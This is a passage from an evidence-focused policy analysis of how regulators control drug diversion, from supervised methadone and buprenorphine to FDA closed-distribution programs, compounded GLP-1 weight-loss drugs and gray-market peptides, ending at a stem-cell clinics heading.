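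One weakness of the measure is that it falls whenever prescribing grows faster than deaths. Prescribing per person increased 18-fold in Scotland and sevenfold in England. If the additional patients were more stable than the earlier ones, deaths per dose would have fallen somewhat even without supervision. Straight Statistics' *How better methadone prescribing has saved more than 2,500 lives* estimates that better prescribing prevented over 2,600 methadone-only deaths between 2001 and 2008, but this estimate has the same problem. Still, steady growth in prescribing can't easily explain why Scotland's rate dropped from about 20 to three in four years.

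Strang and colleagues did not measure how many patients supervision drove away. Some patients can't manage frequent visits. In *Experiences of non-prescribed opioid use during opioid agonist therapy*, a woman describes taking hydromorphone, another opioid, when she overslept or couldn't get to the clinic for her prescription.

The balance depends on how many patients leave and how dangerous leaving is. Supervision stops saving lives overall when

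share of patients who leave = deaths prevented per patient per year ÷ extra yearly risk of death after leaving.

A million daily doses treat about 2,740 people for a year, so the English decline from 27.1 to 5.8 deaths per million doses amounts to about 7.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients a year. Suppose that supervision caused the entire decline and that leaving treatment adds 25 deaths per 1,000 people a year, a figure invented for illustration. Supervision would then have saved lives on balance unless it drove more than 31% of patients out of treatment.

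Stricter rules could prevent far fewer deaths today, because England's rate of 5.8 methadone-only deaths per million doses amounts to only about 2.1 per 1,000 patients a year. Even a rule that prevented all of them would do more harm than good if more than about 8% of patients left treatment. Buprenorphine causes fewer overdoses, so the acceptable loss of patients would probably be even smaller. English and Scottish pharmacists supervised mainly patients in their first months of treatment, which limits the burden on people who have been stable for years.

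### Take-home doses and British Columbia

The United States relaxed supervision of methadone treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most patients had previously gone to a clinic five or six days a week. According to *Methadone Take-Home Policies and Associated Mortality*, from March 2020 clinics whose state agreed could give stable patients up to 28 days of take-home doses and less stable patients up to 14.

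*Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths* examines monthly deaths from January 2018 to June 2022. The monthly count had been falling by about 1.4 each month. In April 2020 it jumped by 115, then fell by about 3.1 each month. The later decline is reassuring, although its faster pace could be due to chance. Even if the faster pace was real, deaths would have needed more than five years to return to their earlier trend.

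The jump doesn't prove that take-home doses killed people either, because the pandemic also disrupted treatment and left many people alone, and fentanyl was spreading. *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities* found that after the change, the trend in deaths improved in the centers of large cities, worsened in counties around small towns, and did not change in the other four types of area. Take-home doses alone can't easily explain such different results.

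British Columbia moved in the opposite direction in February 2025, with a different kind of program. Doctors there had been prescribing opioids, mainly hydromorphone, to people at risk from contaminated street drugs, and many patients took them away to use unsupervised. According to a leaked Health Ministry presentation, a significant portion of these opioids was being diverted. The province announced that new patients would have to take each dose in front of a health professional, and that existing patients would move to the same system.

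Critics of the change warned that patients would return to fentanyl. Slaunwhite and colleagues (2024) had linked these prescriptions to a lower risk of death over the following week in the BMJ, but they studied the patients, not the people who bought diverted pills. The British results for methadone are a poor guide to the effects of witnessed dosing in this program because a dose of methadone lasts about a day, while hydromorphone wears off within hours. A patient on hydromorphone may therefore have to visit a pharmacy several times a day.

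### Injections that leave nothing to sell

A long-acting injection of buprenorphine prevents diversion with far fewer visits, because a clinician injects a dose that the body absorbs over a week or a month and the patient takes no tablets home. Patients interviewed for *Long-acting injectable depot buprenorphine from a harm reduction perspective* were glad to escape the people who used to pester them outside the clinic. One woman described "at least thirty people asking to buy", and some patients considered escaping this one of the treatment's greatest benefits.

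But the would-be buyers included people who had dropped out of treatment. If every patient switched to injections, many of these people would lose their usual source of buprenorphine, and some would use fentanyl instead. *Examining buprenorphine diversion through a harm reduction lens* simulated the end of all diversion in a population where half of patients had been diverting some of their buprenorphine. Ending diversion raised the five-year total of fatal overdoses from 10,658 to 10,741, or by 0.78%. The uncertainty range for each total was well over a thousand deaths wide, so the result suggests that ending diversion would make little difference either way.

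### After the American license ended

For two decades, American doctors needed a special license to treat addiction with buprenorphine. The license required extra training and at first limited doctors to 30 patients in their first year. *Buprenorphine Maintenance for Opioid Dependence in Public Sector Healthcare* reports that only 3% of primary care physicians had the license, and in 2011 only 7% of counties had 20 or more prescribers.

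Congress ended the requirement in a law that took effect around the start of 2023. Any clinician with a standard registration to prescribe controlled drugs can now prescribe buprenorphine after eight hours of training in addiction. McKenna reports that the number of prescribers rose as the government eased its rules over the years. But in July 2026 she reported that fewer than 20% of people with opioid addiction were receiving any approved medication.

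The license was only one of several barriers. Family doctors had also complained of too little time, untrained staff and patients they didn't trust. Patients still face high costs, stigma, long distances and pharmacies that won't supply the drug. Fentanyl has added another difficulty, because a first dose of buprenorphine can displace other opioids from the brain's receptors and cause sudden withdrawal. Estimates of how often this happens to fentanyl users vary widely (Garneau, Strain and Fingerhood, 2026, *Challenges With Buprenorphine Initiation in the Fentanyl Era*).

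McKenna does not compare diversion before and after the license ended. Vermont tested a more tolerant approach in 2021, when it removed criminal penalties for possessing up to about two weeks' supply of diverted buprenorphine. Overdose deaths did not fall as supporters had hoped, perhaps because only 28% of the drug users and patients surveyed knew about the change. Among those who knew, 4% said it had led them to take more of the diverted drug, so the law seems to have done little harm.

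The growth of telemedicine raised new concerns about diversion. Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 American physicians, 15 of whom prescribed buprenorphine, for *Perceptions of stimulant and buprenorphine diversion and strategies to address it*. Many thought remote visits made diversion easier because patients could mislead them or see several doctors, and drug testing was less reliable. Others saw no added risk. The physicians also disagreed about whether diverted buprenorphine was a problem, since it might prevent an overdose.

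These are opinions from a small sample, and they don't show whether telemedicine increased diversion. The evidence that telemedicine helps patients stay in treatment is better. In Kentucky and Ohio in 2020, people who started buprenorphine remotely were slightly more likely to still be taking it 90 days later than those who started in person. The federal government made remote prescribing permanent in 2025.

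Most of the physicians applied the same checks to remote and in-person patients, most commonly a search of the state's prescription database. When they suspected diversion, some gave the patient another chance or required more frequent visits, while others stopped prescribing or dismissed the patient. Dismissed patients, including those wrongly suspected, may turn to a dealer.

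## Drugs dispensed through a closed system: sodium oxybate and fentanyl products

Patients whose doctors check a state prescription database can still use any pharmacy, but the United States allows some drugs to be dispensed only through a program that the manufacturer runs under federal rules. One such program, for the sleep-disorder drug sodium oxybate, has recorded hardly any diversion. Another, for fast-acting fentanyl, let doctors prescribe the drug to thousands of patients for whom it was dangerous.

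### What a REMS requires

Since 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a manufacturer to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The mildest programs only provide leaflets for patients and letters to doctors. Stricter ones limit who may handle the drug. FDA (2018) lists six possible restrictions: training or certification for prescribers, certification for pharmacies, dispensing only in certain settings, proof that the patient meets conditions for safe use, monitoring of each patient, and a patient registry. In late 2014, 39 of about 75 programs had such restrictions, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*.

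FDA may impose these restrictions only on a drug it would otherwise keep off the market, and they must not unduly burden patients' access. The manufacturer runs the program and regularly sends FDA assessments of how well the program works. Most of the evidence on these controls therefore comes from companies that profit from the drugs.

### The path of one prescription

Sodium oxybate treats narcolepsy, which causes severe daytime sleepiness and often cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control. It is chemically the same as the street drug GHB. *Illicit gamma-Hydroxybutyrate (GHB) and Pharmaceutical Sodium Oxybate (Xyrem®)* (Carter, Pardi and colleagues, 2009) says GHB was a legal food supplement in the 1980s, until reports emerged of its use in nightclubs and sexual assaults. In 2000 the US government banned non-medical use. Two years later the FDA approved sodium oxybate under the brand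 name Xyrem, with closed distribution from the start.

*The Xyrem® (Sodium Oxybate) Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Program* (Strunc, Black and colleagues, 2021) describes how a prescription moves through the system. The doctor first studies the drug's risks and enrolls. Doctor and patient then sign a form that links them in a central database. The prescription goes to the only pharmacy in the country that dispenses the drug, where staff check the doctor's enrollment, state license and federal registration number. A pharmacist counsels the patient and ships at most a 90-day supply directly to them. The patient or another adult they have chosen must sign for the package. After three failed delivery attempts, the courier returns it to the pharmacy.

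The pharmacy also watches for signs of trouble after delivery. If a patient asks for an early refill or reports a spilled or stolen bottle, the pharmacist has to file a report, review the patient's earlier reports and tell the doctor. One spill may be an accident, but because every report is kept in the same place, the pharmacist can spot a patient who reports one every month.

### The sodium oxybate record

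In the year starting in late December 2016, the pharmacy sent 146,426 shipments to 17,037 patients. Couriers lost 13 shipments, containing 26 bottles, and never recovered them. The pharmacy notified doctors of 343 cases of possible misuse, 31 of possible abuse and 22 of possible diversion (about one for every 770 patients). No patient had overlapping prescriptions or received the drug under more than one name.

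An earlier count by Carter and colleagues is even lower, with five known cases of diversion among about 26,000 patients between the drug's launch and March 2008, or one for every 5,200 patients. They also counted six thefts that might have led to diversion, nine thefts in which the drug was taken along with other belongings, and 22 losses with no sign of theft.

The absence of overlapping prescriptions is the most convincing of these results, because a single pharmacy with one database makes doctor shopping difficult. Delivery losses are also hard to miss, since someone usually complains when a package doesn't arrive.

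Like a prescription database, however, the pharmacy's records don't show who takes the drug, so the true number of diversions is

recorded diversions ÷ share of diversions that anyone reports.

If the pharmacy heard about one diversion in 100 (an invented figure), the five cases would imply 500, or about 2% of patients. Confidential interviews can produce much higher figures than official records, as the Swedish research on buprenorphine showed. Most of the data on sodium oxybate come from its maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, and several of Strunc's co-authors worked there.

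Independent monitoring also found little sign of a trade. *Monitoring Sodium Oxybate Abuse the Real-World*, by Reynolds, Black and colleagues, found no cases of diversion reported by police in 2022 and 2023. A website where people submit street prices received only one entry for the drug in those two years. But police departments choose whether to take part in the monitoring, and a small trade among friends might never appear in either source.

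Their survey seems to contradict this. Between 0.14% and 0.17% of respondents said they had used prescription oxybate non-medically in the past year. Among all American adults, that would be roughly 400,000 people, more than 20 times the number of patients in 2017. Diverted bottles could hardly supply so many. Some respondents probably took street GHB and thought it was the prescription drug, or answered carelessly. A few such errors can greatly inflate the estimate when the true figure is close to zero.

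### Cheap GHB as a rival explanation

Demand for diverted sodium oxybate may have been low because people who wanted the effects of GHB had easier sources than narcolepsy patients. GHB is fairly easy to make, and the body converts two industrial chemicals, GBL and 1,4-butanediol, into it. *Mind the G(ap)*, a study of users in Germany, describes both chemicals as cheap and easy to get. The United States controls GBL, but no federal rule covered 1,4-butanediol when Carter and colleagues wrote.

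Demand for GHB itself also seems to have been small and falling. The share of drug samples containing GHB or GBL in American police laboratories fell by 83% between 2000 and 2007. In school surveys from roughly the same period, about 1% of students or fewer reported using GHB in the past year.

Researchers can't easily separate the effect of the closed system from the effect of low demand because sodium oxybate has never been on the American market without tight controls. With OxyContin, they were able to compare misuse before and after the redesign. A central pharmacy can supply a drug of abuse to thousands of patients with little detected diversion, but this doesn't establish that the same system would work as well if outsiders were willing to pay a high price.

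It also doesn't show what would happen with many more patients. About 70% of the doctors who prescribed sodium oxybate in 2017 had one to three patients on it. *Review of pharmacological therapies in fibromyalgia syndrome* reports that the FDA refused to approve the drug for fibromyalgia, a common pain disorder, partly over concerns about diversion.

### Enrollment without a check on patients

The closed system for fast-acting fentanyl products also used enrolled doctors, certified pharmacies and registered patients. These lozenges, tablets and sprays deliver fentanyl through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA calls them transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) medicines and approved them only for cancer patients whose pain breaks through the opioids they already take around the clock. These patients are tolerant to opioids, but a dose can stop the breathing of someone who isn't.

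Earlier safety programs for individual fentanyl products had failed. FDA had received reports of deaths among patients who took one of the products, Fentora, for migraine or back pain. In March 2012 the manufacturers launched a shared safety program, called a REMS, for the whole class of products. By 2017 it covered fewer patients than the sodium oxybate program but included tens of thousands of pharmacies.

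| 2016–17 | Sodium oxybate | TIRF medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Patients supplied | 17,037 | 6,984 |
| Prescribers | 4,524 active | 6,606 enrolled |
| Pharmacies | 1 | 42,615 |
| Patient enrollment | Before the first shipment | Automatic with the first prescription |

The TIRF program had about one patient for every six pharmacies, so most pharmacists could have had little experience with these drugs. Their computers checked through the insurance claims network that the doctor and pharmacy were enrolled, but this did not establish whether the patient had cancer or was taking another opioid. A patient could also fill up to three prescriptions in the first ten working days before the doctor sent in a signed agreement.

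FDA also soon weakened the agreement. Doctors originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant." Some doctors and the manufacturers complained that this restricted clinical judgment, so in November 2013 FDA changed the wording to have doctors confirm that they understood opioid tolerance and knew the danger to patients without it. A doctor could sign this truthfully and still prescribe the drug to a patient with no tolerance.

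Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, used Medicare records from 2010 to 2014 to see whether the program changed prescribing. Their basic equation was

monthly prescribing rate = starting level + a × months + b × program in force + c × months since it began + error.

Prescribing had been falling by 1% a month before the program. It dropped by 27% when the program began, but then rose by 2% a month and was near its old level by mid-2013. The drop was almost identical for patients with and without cancer, so the paperwork deterred use by cancer patients, the intended group, about as much as use by others. Over the whole period, 67% of the patients had no cancer diagnosis in the year they filled a prescription.

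The rebound coincided with the rise of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose manufacturer reportedly sold it aggressively and helped doctors and patients through the enrollment process. The number of prescribers stayed low, so fewer doctors were writing more prescriptions each. Enrollment seems to have deterred occasional prescribers more than the heaviest prescribers.

The program did have one lasting benefit. Before it began, about 30% of patients starting a TIRF medicine had no known opioid tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the program started and kept falling. But many patients without known tolerance still received a drug that could kill them at the first dose.

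### Warnings that led to no action

For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents through a public records request. In these documents, the manufacturers' own analysis after four years found that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) were not opioid-tolerant, although FDA's 2018 briefing gives the figure as 42%. A later analysis by product put the share between 34.6% and 55.4%. Fleischman and colleagues' Medicare figure is lower, probably in part because they counted patients as tolerant if they had taken enough opioids in any of several periods.

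Ignorance explains little of this prescribing. In a survey a year after the program began, 87% of prescribers knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients without tolerance. Three years later, 34% said they prescribed them for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. This resembled a failure of vetted access, in which an approved user uses a restricted product for an unapproved purpose. It was not diversion in the usual sense, because American doctors may legally prescribe a drug for an unapproved use.

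The program's rules allowed the manufacturers to suspend or remove doctors who prescribed to patients without opioid tolerance. In five years they reported no such prescribing and removed nobody for it. They looked for violations mainly in program reports, calls to the help line and other tips, while the insurance data that revealed the problem were analyzed separately. Removing a doctor would also have reduced the manufacturers' sales.

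FDA usually took eight to ten months to answer each annual report, and often responded by requesting more data. In August 2015, more than three years after the program's launch, it asked for an analysis of insurance claims. In December 2017 it concluded that the program was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives." Rollman and colleagues found no request in those five years for a claims-based count of patients without cancer, though Fleischman and colleagues later showed that such a count was possible.

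FDA also had reason to worry about making access harder. Prescriptions for TIRF medicines fell from 167,000 in 2010 to 40,000 in 2017, and the agency couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the program, insurance rules or greater caution about opioids. Yet reports of abuse per prescription appeared to rise over the same years, based on a small number of cases.

In December 2020 FDA approved a stricter version of the program. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers* (2024), doctors now had to document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies had to verify it before dispensing. A new registry tracked patients for overdoses and other harm. The new version addressed the main weakness of the original program, but it came late. According to FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024), the manufacturers stopped production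 in September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients remained, although FDA had not asked them to.

### Buying isotretinoin outside the program

A closed system can also fail when buyers go around it. Isotretinoin treats severe acne but causes serious birth defects. Since 2006, a program called iPLEDGE has required American patients who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests to keep receiving the drug. In 2007, the FDA warned people not to buy isotretinoin from websites, some of which sold it without a prescription.

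Someone who buys isotretinoin outside the program skips its tests and warnings as well as its paperwork. The program has no record of the purchase, so its figures may look better when its riskiest patients leave. Because a foreign seller can supply the drug, it doesn't have to come out of the American system the way a diverted bottle of sodium oxybate does.

### What closed systems cost

Patients sometimes wait for their medicine while doctors and pharmacies sort out the paperwork. When the TIRF program initially rejected a prescription, processing took an average of about seven days in 2016–17, up from two days a few years earlier. A minority of very long delays raised the average; the median was about two days, which is still a long time for a cancer patient in severe pain.

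Some doctors avoid the trouble by not prescribing the drug. *A Practical Guide to the Therapy of Narcolepsy and Hypersomnia Syndromes* lists the difficulty of prescribing sodium oxybate among the reasons for its limited use. A critic quoted in Pain News Network's *Cancer Patients Abandoned When Fentanyl Painkillers Discontinued* blamed the stricter TIRF rules for driving doctors away, but the drugs were also very expensive and insurers often refused to cover them.

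Closed distribution can also protect a manufacturer from competition. A company that wants to sell a generic version needs samples of the original drug for testing, and the original maker can cite the restrictions as a reason to refuse. The companies may also have to agree on a shared safety program, which gives the original maker another way to delay. AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl* reports that generic manufacturers complained to FDA about such delays. In 2019 Congress gave generic manufacturers the right to sue for samples.

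Jazz also patented parts of its distribution system for sodium oxybate. It got one of these patents onto FDA's official list of drug patents, which allowed it to delay a competing product by suing. Avadel, which was seeking approval for a once-nightly version, challenged the listing. Jazz argued that the patent covered a way of using the drug, because patients could get it only through the restricted system. In February 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the patent covered a system rather than a way of using the drug, and ordered Jazz to have it removed from the list. FDA approved Avadel's drug that May. The dispute is another reason for caution about Jazz's data, since the company had a commercial interest in showing that its system was both effective and necessary.

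FDA can also decide that a program's benefits no longer justify its burdens, as it did with clozapine in 2025. Clozapine can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it occasionally causes a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. According to *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science*, the clozapine program used five of the six kinds of restriction, including a patient registry and monitoring. Doctors had to report blood test results, and missing paperwork could interrupt treatment.

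In November 2024 FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the program was unnecessary. In February 2025 FDA stopped expecting doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part, and in June it formally ended the program. FDA still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacies no longer need to see the results before they dispense the drug.

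## Weight-loss drugs, unapproved peptides and stem-cell clinics

Closed distribution leaves patients with one lawful source of a drug. The US government did nearly the opposite with the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide, letting pharmacies sell their own copies of the patented medicines for about two years or more. The trade in copies continued after that permission ended. Sellers of unapproved peptides and stem-cell treatments have also claimed legal exemptions, so Americans can buy these products from ordinary-looking websites and clinics.

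### How a shortage made copies legal

The Danish company Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. The American company Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Zepbound for weight loss. Both are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Demand soon exceeded what the companies could make. The FDA put Wegovy on its shortage list in March 2022, Ozempic that August and tirzepatide that December, according to Buntz (2026), in *FDA logs more than 1,700 adverse event reports involving compounded semaglutide*.

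The listings mattered because a shortage lets American pharmacies make their own copies of a drug that is on the market, which they normally can't do. Making a medicine this way is called compounding, and it exists for patients whose needs no approved drug can meet, such as someone allergic to an inactive ingredient. Ordinary compounding pharmacies fill prescriptions for individual patients under state supervision. Larger outsourcing facilities make drugs in bulk, and in most cases FDA lets them start from raw ingredients only if the ingredient is on a list of clinically needed substances or the finished drug is in shortage. FDA doesn't review any compounded drug for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale.

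Copies cost about $150 to $300 a month when the brands cost more than $1,000, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Moves to Permanently Close the Door on Compounded GLP-1s* (2026). Telehealth companies, which arrange prescriptions online, advertised the copies directly to the public. Buntz cites an internal sales dashboard from Empower Pharmacy in Houston that showed revenue of $311 million in the first ten months of 2024, 66% of it (about $205 million) from GLP-1 drugs.

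FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. An association of outsourcing facilities sued, arguing that the agency had acted too quickly. FDA gave pharmacies grace periods to wind down, the last of which ended on May 22, 2025.

### After the permission ended

Sellers could still use the exemption for medicines tailored to individual patients. A pharmacy can change the dose or add an ingredient, such as vitamin B12, and describe the result as tailored instead of a copy. Foley & Lardner's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products* reports that FDA may still treat semaglutide with B12 as a copy, for example when the amounts of both are within 10% of those in products already on the market. But this FDA policy did not have the force of law.

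In spring 2026 FDA proposed to keep semaglutide, tirzepatide and liraglutide off the list of ingredients for outsourcing facilities. Frier Levitt's *FDA Proposes to Exclude GLP‑1 Receptor Agonists from the 503B Bulks List* explains that the agency treats clinical need as separate from cost, so a patient's inability to afford Wegovy wouldn't count as clinical need. The proposal would stop bulk production unless another shortage occurred, but it doesn't directly affect ordinary compounding pharmacies, according to Orrick's *FDA Moves to Shut the Door on Large-Scale Compounding of GLP-1 Drugs* (2026). Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Safety risks in the GLP-1 market* (2026) reports that some of these supposedly small pharmacies now produce as much as a drug manufacturer. The Partnership, whose members include pharmacy organizations, campaigns for tighter enforcement.

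FDA was slow to act against individual sellers. It was largely quiet until September 2025, when it sent more than 55 warning letters to online sellers, mostly about misleading advertising, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA puts compounded weight loss drug advertising in its crosshairs*. *FDA and Novo Nordisk Warned of GLP-1 Telehealth Compounding Takedown. What's Next?* (2026), a commentary in Pharmacy Times, says the letters felt like "compliance theater" at the time. FDA sent 30 more in February 2026 and 25 in June. In the first half of the year, it also sent 50 letters to facilities that compounded the drugs, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2026). In September 2026, it warned a major pharmacy about making copies in "inordinate amounts", CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports. That was 16 months after the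 last wind-down period ended.

Warning letters to websites may achieve little because websites are easy to replace. Buntz found several storefronts that listed the same doctors, medical networks and pharmacies. One of them, MEDVi, had received a warning letter in February, although the company said FDA had addressed it to an affiliate. If FDA closed one storefront, the same pharmacies could supply the next, just as merchants who sell Claude accounts can supply another reseller. Action against a pharmacy would interrupt many storefronts at once.

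The manufacturers also went to court. Novo Nordisk says it has filed 132 lawsuits in 40 states and won 44 permanent injunctions, but these counts don't show how many patients stopped buying copies. In January 2026 it estimated that as many as 1.5 million Americans were still using compounded GLP-1 drugs. Novo has an interest in a high figure because it blames copies for lost sales and wants the government to act. Buntz cites a study in JAMA Health Forum that gives some independent support for a large market. It identified 75 clinics and medical spas offering copies in Oklahoma and West Virginia alone.

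The estimates of users and revenue are hard to reconcile. If 1.5 million people each paid $150 a month all year, they would spend $2.7 billion, but bankers put pharmacies' revenue from compounded weight-loss drugs at no more than $1 billion a year. Several things could explain the gap: telehealth companies keep part of what patients pay, many patients stop after a few months, the two estimates may refer to different periods, and Novo may have overcounted users. It is unclear from these figures whether the market grew or shrank after May 2025.

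### Whether lower official prices brought buyers back

Novo Nordisk began selling Wegovy directly to patients who pay cash for $499 a month in March 2025, and both manufacturers later cut their prices further. By spring 2026, four weeks of Wegovy cost $199 to $349 and four weeks of Zepbound cost $299 to $449, depending on the dose. These prices come from Mendias and Awan (2026), in *Evaluation of Research Grade Peptides Marketed Directly to Consumers Reveals Extensive Variability*, who compared the cost of a full course at the doses used in the main clinical trials. Dividing their totals by the number of four-week periods gives these averages:

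| Average cost of four weeks | Semaglutide | Tirzepatide |
|---|---|---|
| Powder labeled for research | $57 | $253 |
| Compounding pharmacy | $294 | $528 |
| Manufacturer's cash price | $331 | $438 |

During the shortage, a copy had saved a patient at least $700 a month. By these figures, a semaglutide copy now saved $37, and a tirzepatide copy cost $90 more than the original. The actual savings were probably larger for many patients, because Mendias and Awan multiplied a price per milligram by a high dose. If a semaglutide copy still cost $150 to $300 a month, it saved $31 to $181. Even so, patients had much less reason to prefer a copy than when the brand cost them $1,000.

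Many patients may have returned to the brands, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Mendias and Awan compared only prices. The manufacturers' cash sales don't show the number either, because they include people who had never bought a copy. About ten months after its first price cut, Novo estimated that 1.5 million people were using copies, which suggests that lower prices had not ended the trade by then. The estimate doesn't show how many more people would have been buying copies without the lower prices.

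Sellers' own figures suggest growth, but they are weak evidence. The New York Times, relying partly on MEDVi's financial records, reported that the company had sales of $401 million in 2025 and might reach $1.8 billion in 2026. One seller can also grow while others shrink. *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, November 2026) still described compounded weight-loss drugs as a lucrative business for telehealth companies. A study that followed people who bought copies in 2024 could show how many later bought the brand-name drug, moved to research powders or stopped treatment.

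A copy can still be priced far below the official drug. In February 2026 Hims & Hers, a large telehealth company, planned to sell a compounded version of the Wegovy pill for $49 a month, according to Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies*. The company withdrew the plan after the FDA promised swift action and Novo threatened to sue, but Novo sued for patent infringement anyway. A manufacturer that has to recover the cost of research and trials can't easily match the prices of sellers who don't, so price cuts alone may not be enough to stop copies.

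### Powders labeled for research

The cheapest source in the table is websites outside the pharmacy system. Semaglutide and tirzepatide are peptides (short chains of amino acids), and many websites sell peptides as powders labeled "for research use only", which buyers inject without a prescription.

The best-known example is retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug from Eli Lilly. In July 2026 the company was still preparing to apply for approval (Jensen, 2026, *Lilly, with new data, to seek FDA approval of obesity drug retatrutide*). By then, powders sold under that name were already available online and in at least two Brooklyn corner shops (Becker's Hospital Review, *The $100M ‘gray market’ of peptides*). Lower prices for Wegovy or Zepbound do little to help a buyer who specifically wants retatrutide, because no pharmacy can lawfully sell it.

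FDA says a research label doesn't make these sales legal. In a March 2026 letter to the seller Gram Peptides, FDA (2026) said the company's website showed it intended its products for human use. The agency also forbids pharmacies to compound retatrutide, and it has set up an import alert to stop GLP-1 ingredients from factories that haven't shown they meet its manufacturing standards.

Shipments of retatrutide still get through. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fishy Peptide Freight* (2026) found 11 shipments from China in import records for the first quarter of 2026, some declared as several kilograms. At least eight entered the country. The group assumes the shipments were for illicit sale because Lilly would not use these suppliers. A kilogram fills 100,000 10-milligram vials, so inspectors would have to catch nearly every package to create a shortage. The group's *Tens of thousands of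 units of retatrutide* (2026) reports that as scrutiny of semaglutide and tirzepatide increased, suppliers changed product descriptions and customs categories and moved to newer drugs.

The size of the trade is uncertain. American imports of hormones and peptides from China reached $328 million in the first nine months of 2025, up from $164 million a year earlier, according to GZERO Media, but that customs category also includes ingredients for lawful products. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated the gray market at $100 million, though its method would miss cash and ordinary card payments. It also identified two Chinese suppliers that had previously sold ingredients for fentanyl and amphetamine and kept the same contact details when they moved to peptides. Some chemical suppliers therefore seem to switch to peptides when enforcement makes other products too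 risky.

### Purity and poisonings

Mendias and Awan also provide the best figures on quality. They used results from Finnrick Analytics, a testing service, for 6,441 samples of 14 peptides from late 2024 to April 2026. Both buyers and sellers send samples to Finnrick. The looser of two standards, modeled on the rules for compounded drugs, required a sample to be at least 98% pure and to contain between 90% and 110% of the labeled amount.

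Under this standard, 41.6% of the samples failed. Most of these were pure enough but contained the wrong amount, and only 2.4% of all samples lacked the advertised peptide. The median sample was 99.8% pure and contained 101.8% of the amount on the label. Retatrutide had the highest pass rate, at 67.8%. Under a stricter standard for manufactured drugs, 71.1% of all samples failed.

A typical buyer therefore gets roughly the right drug but can't rely on the dose. Sellers may send their best batches for testing, and worried buyers may send suspicious ones, so the failure rate in the whole market could be higher or lower than among tested samples. The figures don't measure sterility, which is important for an injection. Among 243 samples tested for bacterial toxins, 15% had measurable levels, and purity did not predict contamination.

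Some of these products are also fake, as are some of the models sold by Claude's resellers. *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof* (Gounder, 2026) reports that CBS News bought a $90 vial sold as retatrutide in Brooklyn, and that University of Iowa scientists found filler and 13 bacterial colonies in it but no peptide. The seller had purity certificates, but the laboratory named on them said they were fake.

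Compounded drugs can have similar problems. FDA (2026) found that Boothwyn Pharmacy had distributed a tirzepatide product that failed sterility testing. FDA has also found products labeled with the names of pharmacies that don't exist or didn't make the product. Nobody has tested compounded drugs on the scale of the Finnrick samples, so we don't know how much pharmacies' copies and research powders differ in quality on average.

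By May 31, 2026, the FDA had received 990 reports of harm linked to compounded semaglutide and more than 730 linked to compounded tirzepatide. These reports don't prove that the drugs caused the harm, but the totals are probably too low because ordinary compounding pharmacies don't have to submit reports.

Poison centers logged 1,000 to 1,500 GLP-1 cases a year before mid-2021 and more than 8,000 in 2023, according to HealthDay (2026). Much of the increase must come from the growing number of users, and most of the cases between 2019 and 2025 were accidental errors with approved drugs. But compounded products carry a particular risk because they often come in vials, so patients have to measure the dose themselves. Drug Topics (2026) describes patients who took ten times too much. About half the GLP-1 calls to one center involve compounded versions, according to Washington Poison Center's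 *Glucagon-like peptide receptors agonist exposures on the rise*.

The Washington center has also received a small but growing number of calls about retatrutide. The Conversation's *Where do peptides come from?* reports that at least six people in the Australian state of Victoria have gone to the hospital after using the drug. Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from these cases without knowing how many people use it.

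### Permission for six peptides

On October 28, 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tried to move some of this trade into pharmacies. It announced that it didn't intend to act against ordinary compounding pharmacies that make six unapproved peptides. The six include BPC-157, which people take for injuries, but not retatrutide. Pharmacies must have a prescription for each patient, use traceable ingredients and report serious side effects. HHS presents the policy partly as a way to confront the black market.

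FDA scientists had recommended against allowing any of the six peptides, according to *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (Steinzor, 2026). An outside committee voted the other way, by 8 to 6 on BPC-157, shortly after FDA appointed eight new members. Gounder reports that six of the eight new members had ties to the wellness industry. She also cites a review of BPC-157 for injuries that found only three human studies, with 30 people in total. A side effect that harmed one user in 100 could easily go unnoticed in a group that small.

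The argument for the policy is that people already inject these drugs, and a licensed pharmacy is safer than an anonymous website. Gounder accepts that a pharmacy is the better source but points out that the policy adds a quality test only for the raw ingredient, not the finished vial. The policy also gives states more pharmacies to supervise, and Law360's *Peptide Sales Put State Pharmacy Enforcement In Focus* raises the question of whether states have the capacity.

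Supply may be another problem. In NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026), the president of two Florida compounding companies said that all the eligible pharmacies in the country together probably couldn't meet demand. His own company will likely make only one of the six peptides. If pharmacies charge much more than websites or run out, many buyers will keep using the websites, while the policy may persuade new people that the drugs are safe. To find out whether the policy works, HHS would need to know how many pharmacy customers had previously bought research powders.

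### Stem-cell clinics

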